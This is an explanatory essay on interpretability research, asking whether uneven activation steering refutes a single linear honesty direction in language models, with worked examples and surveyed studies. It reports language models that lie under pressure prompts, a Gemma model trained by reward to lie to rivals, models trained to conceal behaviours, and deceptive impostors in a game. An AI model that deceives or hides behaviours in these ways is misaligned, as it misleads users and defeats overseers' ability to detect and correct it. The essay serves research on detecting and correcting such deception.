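# Does uneven steering refute a single linear honesty direction?

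## Honesty, truth and directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers. These numbers differ in a fairly regular way between true and false statements, and also between a model instructed to be honest and the same model instructed to lie. In 2023 several research groups computed such a difference as a vector, added it to the model's internal numbers while the model was running, and got more truthful answers. The results encouraged the view that a model represents honesty along one straight line in the space of its internal numbers. But the added vector makes a model more honest on some inputs, has no effect on others, and sometimes makes it less honest. Whether this unevenness refutes the view depends on what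 "honesty" and "a single direction" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model first turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the layers as adding to a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation, written h, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. A forty-token sentence in a forty-layer model has 1,600 activations, so a claim about "the" honesty direction is first a claim about certain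 layers and tokens.

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is another vector, w. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its projection on one fixed direction:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The direction comes from labelled examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes the activation at the last token of each statement, subtracts the average over all statements, and fits a logistic regression with no constant term, so the resulting probe is just a direction. If the probe then classifies new statements well, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but this does not show that later layers use it.

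Steering writes to a direction instead of reading from it. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Some versions scale the push to the size of the activation; *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for instance, uses h + a‖h‖w. The effect on a probe's score is easy to work out:

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

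The score rises by α(w·v) whatever h is. The effect on the model's output can depend on h, because the altered activation then passes through the remaining layers, which are not linear.

### A vector from two averages

The most common way to get a steering vector is the difference of means, which is the average activation on honest examples minus the average on dishonest ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two honest answers have activations (4, 3) and (2, 1), and two dishonest answers have (2, 3) and (0, 1). The honest average is (3, 2), the dishonest average is (1, 2), and the difference is v = (2, 0). Steering with α = 1 moves (0, 1) to (2, 1) and (2, 3) to (4, 3), so both dishonest activations become identical to honest ones.

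The vector v does less well as a probe. It scores the honest answers 8 and 4 and the dishonest ones 4 and 0, so one honest answer ties with a dishonest one. The direction w = (1, −1) separates the two groups, scoring both honest answers 1 and both dishonest ones −1. The examples also vary along the diagonal, perhaps because some answers are longer than others, and this variation affects v's scores but cancels out in w's. Yet w makes a worse steering vector. Adding it to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which w scores as honest although it lies outside the range that the honest examples cover.

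Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that when another feature is not perpendicular to truth, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from that feature instead of the truth direction itself. They therefore use the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as their candidate for the truth direction. They correct it by the covariance Σ of the examples, with the score θᵀΣ⁻¹x, only when classifying data like the training data. A direction can also classify examples accurately but have little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents how desirable a described situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all.

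The usual measure of a lie detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, with ties counting half. Flipping the sign of v makes it a lie detector that scores the lies −4 and 0 and the honest answers −8 and −4. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The flipped w gets 1. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 is inverted, meaning it ranks honest answers above lies more often than the reverse. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

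### Truth, correctness and honesty

A probe's scores can be inverted because its training data did not separate the truth from the expected answer, even if the model has not hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu (2026) gives an example in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which a model's prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the first probe's training data could not determine which one it would track. The second probe also had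 about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from including conversations where the two differ. It does show that the bit could still be read from the activations, though possibly only as a copy of the prompt.

Studies of "truthfulness" often treat three separate properties as one. The first is the truth of a statement, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Marks and Tegmark study only this property, using sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and explicitly exclude question answering, deception, and compliance with requests for wrong answers. The second is the correctness of the model's answer. If a user asks whether Denver is in Vietnam and the model replies "no", the answer is correct even though the statement is false. Finding a direction for correctness requires its own contrast. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*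 (2026) reports that the standard difference vector mostly captured "answer-ness" and separated right from wrong answers much less well than a vector built for that purpose.

Honesty, finally, is a relation between what the model says and what it believes. "Belief" here need not mean anything about minds. Experimenters usually mean the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Take the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

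| The model's belief | What the model says | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no |

The last case is dishonest under the table's definition because the model asserts something it does not believe, but not everyone would call it a lie. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as untruths that a speaker tells while knowing the correct answer.

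The table also shows why a truth vector need not be an honesty vector. A difference of means for truth subtracts rows 2 and 3 from rows 1 and 4, while one for honesty subtracts rows 2 and 4 from rows 1 and 3. If the model knows nearly every fact in the dataset, rows 3 and 4 are almost empty and the two subtractions give almost the same vector. Some studies empty those rows on purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks the model each question five times and discards the questions on which its normal answer is wrong, to test whether a detector recovers knowledge that the model certainly has. This design suits that purpose, but such data cannot be used to tell whether a direction follows truth or honesty.

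*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first makes a statement, S, in response to a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. Its belief, B, comes from its replies to neutral questions about the same proposition, which are repeated to check that the replies agree. Where the prompt supplies the facts, the test takes those as B. A second language model maps the replies to definite answers. The model lies if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from the ground truth. The automatic verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a validation sample.

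Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Some newer models do not follow this trend. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, from June 2026, found two of seven recent models to be far more honest than their training compute would predict, and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* has top scores of about 96%. That score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive replies count in a model's favour, and a steering vector that only made a model more evasive would raise its honesty score. According to Scale Labs, between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or come from models with no stable belief.

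### Where the single direction came from

Three papers from 2023 developed the idea that one direction might represent truth or honesty, but they did not all study the same property.

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common human misconceptions, to train a separate probe on each attention head, the component of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. The probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were much less reliable. The researchers then shifted the output of the 48 most accurate heads while the model was answering, each head along its own direction. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, this raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The direction between the mean activations for false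 and true answers worked best, raising that score from 30.5% to 42.3% in a comparison on LLaMA-7B, against 34.8% for the probe's direction and 31.2% for a random one. The labels marked whether answers were factually correct, so the experiment was only indirectly about honesty. A second probe at right angles to the first still beat chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction.

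Marks and Tegmark provide the strongest evidence for a general truth direction. They computed a difference-of-means vector from statements about cities and their negations, then added it to the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models near the end of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which the models had to label TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means that the vector had no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector to false statements scored 0.85 and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for the logistic regression direction. A vector from one topic therefore controlled the model's verdicts on another, but pushing false statements towards "true" made those verdicts wrong, which is different from making the model honest.

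Their evidence for one shared direction also had gaps. The lines that separated true from false in different datasets aligned "often, but not always". The lines for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements pointed in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. A vector from text that was only likely or unlikely, with no facts in it, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model.

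*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a linear truth direction can arise, by reproducing one in a one-layer toy transformer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false, so distinguishing the two kinds of text improved next-token prediction. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. This mechanism gives no reason to expect a similar direction for honesty.

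Only Zou and colleagues looked for a direction for honesty itself. They gave models true statements together with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, took the differences between the paired activations, and kept the main axis along which those differences varied. This vector distinguished the two instructions on new examples with over 90% accuracy. In a small demonstration, adding it made a model answer truthfully even when the prompt asked for a lie, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. A fixed vector raised multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores modestly, from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion one. When the researchers computed a new vector for each input, by running it under both an honest and a dishonest prompt, the scores reached 47.9% and 54.0%. They had suspected that a fixed vector would do less well because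 it pushes activations the same way whatever the input. Later steering has done better on average. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, though the gains were much larger in some kinds of scenario than in others.

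## How much honesty steering varies

The rise in Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score is an average over many prompts, so it does not show how steering affected any one of them. The effect on a single input is called steering efficacy. It is the change that a steering vector produces in a chosen measure of behaviour, such as the probability of an honest answer or whether the model lies.

### Four patterns behind one average

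Steering's efficacy can be uneven in four ways. Steering can shift the model's answers in the intended direction on every input, but much further on some than on others. It can have no effect on some inputs. It can make the model less honest on some inputs, which researchers call anti-steerable. It can also work in one context and fail in another, for example by correcting factual answers but leaving sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) unchanged. The table gives invented efficacies for four inputs, two from each of two contexts.

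| Pattern | Context A | Context B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even effect | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1 |
| Different sizes | +0.5, +1.5 | +0.5, +1.5 | +1 |
| No effect on some inputs | 0, +2 | 0, +2 | +1 |
| Reversed on some inputs | −1, +3 | −1, +3 | +1 |
| Works in one context only | +2, +2 | 0, 0 | +1 |

All five rows have the same average. Averaging the two contexts separately would distinguish the last row, but the other four would still have identical averages.

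In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu steered the model along the direction of his first probe, which was fitted only on conversations with allies. When the secret bit was 1, reversing the sign of the push raised truthful answers from 81 to 432 out of 504. When the bit was 0, every answer was false with either sign. An average over both bits would show a large improvement in honesty, even though answers improved only when the bit was 1.

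### Steering one input at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Most of the datasets test for a persona or attitude, such as a political view, an interest in science or a willingness to accept new goals. Each question has two answers, A and B, one of which expresses the trait. For each dataset, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the answer letter, then added it at the last token of new questions, always at the same layer.

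Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the input's steerability. If m climbs evenly from −3 to 3 over that range, the slope is 6/3 = 2. If m falls evenly from 1 to −2, the slope is −1 and the input is anti-steerable.

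Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In datasets with a high median slope, most inputs clustered around the median. Datasets with a low median often had two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero, and in many of these datasets almost half the inputs had negative slopes. A weak overall effect could therefore come from two strong, opposite effects that nearly cancelled out.

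Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector might work better when the answer with the trait was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced these options in the training data. This bias explained a large part of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained. Datasets on which steering worked well in one model also tended to be those on which it worked well in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that its success depends largely on the questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) follows this up by looking for geometric properties of the activations that predict which vectors will be unreliable.

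Tan and colleagues also tested the fourth pattern by taking a vector from conversations with one prompt and applying it under another that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually did so under the new one, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were smaller on average. Transfer also tended to be worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, though this relationship was weak. This matters for honesty because an honesty vector is usually meant to correct a model that is behaving unlike its normal self.

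The study provides little direct evidence about honesty. TruthfulQA is one of the 40 datasets, but Tan and colleagues plot it with the rest and draw no separate conclusion about it. None of their tests compares what a model says with what it believes. The "almost half" figure comes from certain datasets, mostly about personas and attitudes, in two older models. It shows that a vector can appear to work while having the opposite effect on many inputs, but it does not estimate how often this happens with an honesty vector.

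### One vector against several kinds of dishonesty

The best recent results for honesty look much more uniform. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a vector built from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts that differ only in a closing instruction, either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The researchers had the model answer both, averaged the activations over each answer, and fitted a logistic regression to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. Some logistic regression directions steer poorly, but that was less of a concern here because the resulting direction was close to the difference of means.

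They then steered two models in three ways. The first method adds the same vector everywhere. The other two skip tokens whose activations already lie on the honest side of the classifier's boundary.

| Method | MASK honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Fixed vector: the same push for every token | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Target: moves tokens on the dishonest side to a set point on the honest side | 81.2% | 78.4% |
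| Mirror: pushes tokens on the dishonest side in proportion to their distance from the boundary | 75.5% | 76.0% |

The improvement on Llama was largest on MASK tests that pressured the model to misstate facts that it knew or that the prompt supplied, and it was modest for statistics. The paper charts this breakdown without listing the values. In an earlier version, which used a vector from 90 other scenarios, the gains were also weaker on statistics, as well as on text continuations. They were strongest on the kinds of test that most resembled the training scenarios.

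The totals also allow for reversals, in which steering turns an honest answer into a lie. Under MASK's usual scoring, the best method cut the share of lies from 46.4% to 18.8%. Reversals could make up anywhere from none to 18.8% of all examples, the maximum if steering corrected every original lie. The earlier version of the paper also used a stricter score, which counts the model as honest only if it stays honest under all ten prompts that press it to lie about the same thing. Scores on this test were lower both with and without steering, so a vector that worked against one prompt could fail against another.

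The researchers argue that this one direction corrects dishonesty from four unrelated sources. In MASK, the prompt pressures the model to lie. In the game Among Us, impostors must deceive the crewmates to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. In AuditBench, developers have trained models to conceal a behaviour, and an AI investigator using the vector uncovered it about 85% of the time, compared with about 40% without steering. The fourth source was training on risky financial advice, which had made a Llama model broadly misaligned. Steering raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, although the vector came from the model before that training.

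This is good evidence that one vector can be useful well outside the data it came from, but weaker evidence that all of the effect is honesty. Crewmates would also win more often if steering simply made the impostors play badly, and the target method did damage Llama's general abilities. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a steered model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the unsteered model. Llama steered with the target method won only about 9% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. With the mirror method it won about 42%, so that method's smaller effect in Among Us is better evidence about deception. The result also held on Qwen, where the target method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most about 0.6 points.

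*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, tests the Qwen vector in a game where one of four players knows which of four rooms is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. Deception fell steadily as the steering became stronger, until it occurred in none of 49 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 7%. The study counts keeping quiet as deception, so the vector affected more than false statements.

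These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' findings because the honesty studies mostly report totals, while Tan and colleagues measured a slope for each input. A vector that removes more than half of a model's lies can still be weak or harmful on a substantial minority of inputs.

### Unevenness that comes from the measurement

Some apparent unevenness arises because equal changes inside the model do not produce equal changes in a score. Suppose that m is now the logit of the honest answer minus that of the dishonest one, and that these are the only two options. The probability of honesty is then

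p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Suppose also that steering raises m by exactly 2 on three inputs:

| m before → after | p before → after | Does the preferred answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| −5 → −3 | 0.7% → 4.7% | no |
| −1 → +1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | yes |
| +3 → +5 | 95.3% → 99.3% | no |

Steering shifts the logits equally in all three cases but changes only one answer, so a count of changed answers would show one success and two failures. Such a count can also miss a real effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,024 factual questions in which steering had very little effect where Llama-8B initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, and a much larger effect where it already gave the right answer a high probability. Steering mostly made correct answers more probable without correcting wrong ones.

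In multiple-choice tests, a vector may also promote an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. With the original letters, their vectors shifted the model towards the intended label by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When the researchers reassigned the letters and changed nothing else, that shift became 2.18 under one assignment, 0.02 under another and −0.97 under a third, while the shift towards the original letter stayed above 2.9 throughout. The same vector therefore appeared to work, fail or backfire depending on which letter stood for which answer. On another dataset, of moral judgements, the vectors shifted the model towards the meaning more than the letter.

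Free text avoids the answer letters, but Gao and colleagues found that it could support a different conclusion from multiple choice about the same vector. Raj (2026) found a similar mismatch in *How Far Can You Steer?*, where steering in either direction along a hallucination vector made free-text answers score higher for hallucination. The two formats can also agree. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the difference of means was the best steering method on most datasets in both formats. That supports using multiple choice to compare methods, but it does not show that individual inputs respond alike in the two formats.

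The choice of strength matters too, since most experiments use one setting for every input. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard strengths. The paper calls these prompts anti-steerable, although it describes an absence of effect rather than a reversal. A much stronger push almost always moved their logits, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic. A single strength can also be too strong. When Jayabahu steered along the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation, truthful answers on trials with a secret bit of 1 rose from 41.9% to 52.4%, then fell back to 43.1% when he doubled the push. An experimenter who tested only the stronger setting would conclude that the direction had little effect. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) warns that a uniform push may also turn correct answers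 into wrong ones.

Even at a fixed strength, the effect of steering depends on which tokens the vector is added to. In the tests of the 2026 honesty vector where a system prompt told Llama to hide its mistakes, honesty averaged 24 out of 100 without steering. Adding the fixed vector to all tokens, including the prompt, raised the average to 75, while adding it only to the reply raised it to 38. Steering only the reply could easily make an honesty direction look weak in a model where the same vector has a strong effect when added to all tokens.

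*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a language model acting as judge may mistake for the target behaviour, for instance by scoring nonsense as hallucination. This could explain why both signs of Raj's vector appeared to increase hallucination, especially as some of his steered outputs never ended. How strongly a model can be steered without losing capability also varies. Raj chose strengths expected to lower the score on each of three capability tests by no more than one percentage point, but only 37.5% of these settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

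Reversing the sign of a steering vector helps distinguish a directed effect from general disruption. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests both signs of a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Strong steering with either sign corrected about five of 30 wrong answers and made about five or six of 30 correct answers wrong. Because the two signs had such similar effects, the changes are better explained by general disruption than by a directed effect on correctness. Testing only the positive sign would have shown some answers improving, others getting worse and most staying the same, which looks just like uneven steering of correctness.

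## What a single honesty direction predicts about steering

Uneven steering counts against a single honesty direction only if such a direction would produce even steering. The claim that "the model represents honesty along one direction" can mean at least five different things, and whether it predicts even steering depends on which one is meant.

### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What it asserts | Bearing of uneven steering |
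|---|---|---|
| Decodable | One direction separates honest from dishonest cases in every context | None |
| Used | The model's behaviour depends on where an activation lies along the direction | Some, but indirect |
| Necessary | Removing the component along the direction abolishes the distinction | None |
| Unique | No other direction carries the distinction | Slight |
| Uniform | Equal pushes along the direction have equal effects on every input | Contradicts it |

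Decodability is a claim about unaltered activations, so steering cannot contradict it. In the secret-bit game, the probe that Jayabahu fitted on both kinds of conversation ranked every conversation with a rival correctly. Yet adding its direction to the activations of the model trained to lie, at up to 1.35 times their typical length, made at most two answers in 1,000 truthful. A direction's accuracy as a probe does not predict even the sign of its steering effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a general truth direction that was 85% to 100% accurate on every kind of statement and lie tested. Steering a smaller model along a general direction found in the same way lowered the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.07, while steering along directions fitted to one kind of statement raised it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small.

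Only probes can provide evidence against decodability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth probes can fall to chance when judging a statement requires counting over a list of more than two items. However, a probe's failure to transfer is not conclusive, because narrow training data can fail to pick out a general direction that exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, for example, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the kinds together detected them well.

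Steering gives indirect evidence about whether a model uses a direction. If a push along the direction changes behaviour and random pushes of the same size do not, later layers must respond to the direction, but they may not rely on it when the model isn't being steered. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of reliance. They trained a model to track a hidden two-valued state through a series of moves, then altered its internal record of that state. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for comparable control edits.

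Shih and colleagues tested two ordinary steering vectors, one that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and one that made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without a proper demonstration of the task. At full length they produced 54% and 82% of a reference effect, but when shortened to that typical difference they produced less than 2%. The researchers had chosen settings where steering worked well, and neither task involves honesty. Even so, the result shows that a vector can control an answer by pushing activations much further than the model normally moves them, so successful honesty steering is weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

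Failed steering is weak evidence against a single honesty direction, since the push may have been too small or in the wrong layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a case in which the answer the evidence supports can be read from a stable direction, but pushing along that direction does not flip the model's yes-or-no reply.

Testing whether a direction is necessary requires ablation, which deletes the activation's component along that direction, whereas steering only adds to the activation. When Jayabahu ablated a direction for the secret bit, a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly, so the direction was not necessary for reading it. The model's answers did not change either, but this does not show that the model ignores the bit, because later layers could still read it.

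Evidence that doesn't involve steering already shows that the honesty direction is not unique in at least one model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports five mutually perpendicular directions that each separate truth from falsehood across all the domains tested. These may not be five separate mechanisms, since one distinction can be detectable along many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Uneven steering adds a little to this evidence, because a second direction that later layers also use could preserve the original answer when an experimenter steers along the first, perhaps only on some inputs.

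That leaves uniformity, the one claim that uneven steering contradicts. The refutation works only if the other claims depend on it.

### The argument from uneven steering

Steering effects are easiest to compare in log-odds. If p is the probability of an honest answer, its log-odds are z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. The refutation then runs as follows:

1. If a model represents honesty along a single direction, a push of fixed size along it raises the log-odds of an honest answer equally on every input.
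2. A steering vector for honesty raises the log-odds by different amounts on different inputs, and lowers them on some.
3. Therefore the model does not represent honesty along a single direction.

Joschka Braun draws a similar conclusion about personality and attitudes in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He suggests that steering is unreliable because a fixed vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often nonlinear. He bases this on uneven steering and also on how well the training activations agree with one another and how well they separate.

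In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the opening premise from the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models encode concepts as directions. They write a model's log-odds for a concept as aβ + b, where β is the amount of the concept's direction in the activation and a and b are constants. A push of size m along that direction changes β to β + m, so the log-odds rise by a × m for every input. Their full model, which also includes the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.98.

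However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over many prompts and note that it fits averages better than the raw data. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise defines steerability as the slope of an average, which can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. Besides a single direction, the derivation assumes that the answer depends on the activation through one weighted sum, with the same weight a for every input. A model can store honesty along one direction and still process it differently from prompt to prompt.

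Besides this, the argument moves from a claim about a direction to an observation about a vector that somebody estimated. To get from one to the other, it needs four assumptions that it does not state:

- The vector matches the honesty direction, although experimenters estimate it from a limited set of examples.
- The strength suits every input, so that the push is nowhere too weak to matter or strong enough to disrupt the model.
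- The gain, meaning the change in output per unit of movement along the direction, is constant across inputs.
- Nothing else moves, so that any change in the answer comes from honesty.

### The effect on a single input

A short derivation shows where each assumption enters. Suppose the experimenter steers one token at one layer, where the model computes the activation h for input x. The remaining layers turn h into an answer, so z is a function of h. Its gradient, g(x), is a vector that records how fast z rises as each number in h increases. Replacing h with h + αv then changes z by approximately

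Δz ≈ α·g(x)·v

The experimenter chooses α and v once for all inputs, but g(x) can differ from input to input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) applied the same kind of derivative to image classifiers to calculate how sensitive each image's classification was to a concept such as a texture or pattern.

Suppose v = (2, 0), as in the earlier example with two-number activations, and α = 1. If the gradients on three inputs are (1, 0), (0.1, 3) and (−0.5, 1), the effects on z are 2, 0.2 and −1. The same push raises z on the first input, barely changes it on the second and lowers it on the third. A single direction can still separate the honest activations from the dishonest ones perfectly, because the separation depends on where the activations lie, while the gradient depends on what later layers do with them.

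To separate the assumptions, let d be the true honesty direction, with length 1, and split the steering vector into a part along d and a remainder r at right angles to it, so that v = cd + r. The effect becomes

Δz ≈ αc(g(x)·d) + α(g(x)·r)

The number c measures how much of the vector lies along the honesty direction. If the match is perfect, r is zero and the last term disappears. An imperfect match does no harm to first order if the answer does not respond to r. But if r contains other features that affect the answer, their effect can outweigh that of honesty and reverse the result. The gain is g(x)·d. A fixed push has a uniform effect only when the gain is the same for every input and the last term is negligible.

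*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which the steered activation goes straight to the output, and there the gain is exactly constant. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M depends on the token but not on the context, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore shift by the same amount in every context. In most steering experiments, many layers lie between the steered activation and the output, and they can change the gain. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from a similar approximation. It starts with a term that depends on the input, then removes that dependence by finding the best single vector over a dataset. This vector is a compromise between inputs that need different vectors.

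*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives direct evidence that the gain varies. In its experiment with 1,024 factual questions, steering had much more effect where the model already favoured the right answer. The effect was measured as a difference in log-probabilities, so this pattern is not a by-product of converting scores into percentages.

The gain also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five kinds of simple completion, such as sums and capital cities, on Google's Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small neural network could recover the right answer from the activations for more than 70% of prompts, but steering at the middle of the model had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where applying the model's output step to the activations could already extract some of the answers. Billa concludes that a vector changes an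 answer only if the output step would turn that vector into a preference for the right word. Steering towards particular words is a simpler aim than honesty, but the finding means that a failure at one layer may be weak evidence about the rest of the model.

The formula holds only for small pushes. The largest term it omits grows with α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples that part of the error. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) measures the sensitivity of image classifiers with a push of finite size because the derivative alone misses the curvature. Shih and colleagues examined vectors dozens of times longer than a natural change, which may lie far outside the range where the approximation works. That range can also differ between inputs, so there may be no single strength that suits them all.

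### A constant push of 2 in log-odds

If everything the refutation assumes is true, the vector is exact, the strength is right, the gain is constant and nothing else changes. Steering then adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of honesty on every input, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A 2% chance of an honest answer rises to 13%, 50% rises to 88%, and 95% rises to 99%, so only the middle case changes much, as in the earlier table of three equal pushes.

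Researchers call this flattening saturation. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, about 0.05 at 95% and about 0.02 at 2%. A small push therefore changes p nearly thirteen times as much when the model is 50% likely to lie as when it is 98% likely to lie. Saturation must account for part of the unevenness in the literature.

Saturation cannot explain reversals. The slope p(1 − p) is never negative, so if the log-odds rise, the probability of honesty rises too, however slightly. If the probability falls, the push must have lowered the log-odds on that input.

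When the model has more than two possible answers, steering can raise the odds of honesty against lying, as intended, and still make the honest answer less likely. Suppose the model gives the honest answer 30% of the time, an evasive one 10% and a lie 60%, and steering multiplies the odds of honesty against lying by e, about 2.7, and the odds of evasion against lying by e³, about 20. Evasion then rises to 59% and the honest answer falls to 24%, so an experimenter who tracked only the honest answer would record a reversal.

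Neither effect accounts for the best-documented reversals. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29% to 43% of inputs shifted in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, although the average shift was in the right direction. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half the inputs shifted the wrong way. The paper measured the difference between two answers' logits, which does not saturate and is unaffected by a third answer. So on the inputs that shifted the wrong way, either g(x)·v was negative or the push was too strong for the approximation to hold.

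A negative value need not mean that anything is wrong with the vector. In the secret-bit game, let y be the log-odds that the model answers 1. The log-odds of a truthful answer are then y when the secret bit is 1 and −y when it is 0. A vector that raises y by the same amount on every input therefore makes the model more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. Jayabahu observed an extreme version of this when he steered a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals. At one layer, strong pushes in one direction made every answer truthful when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0. Reversing the push had the opposite effect.

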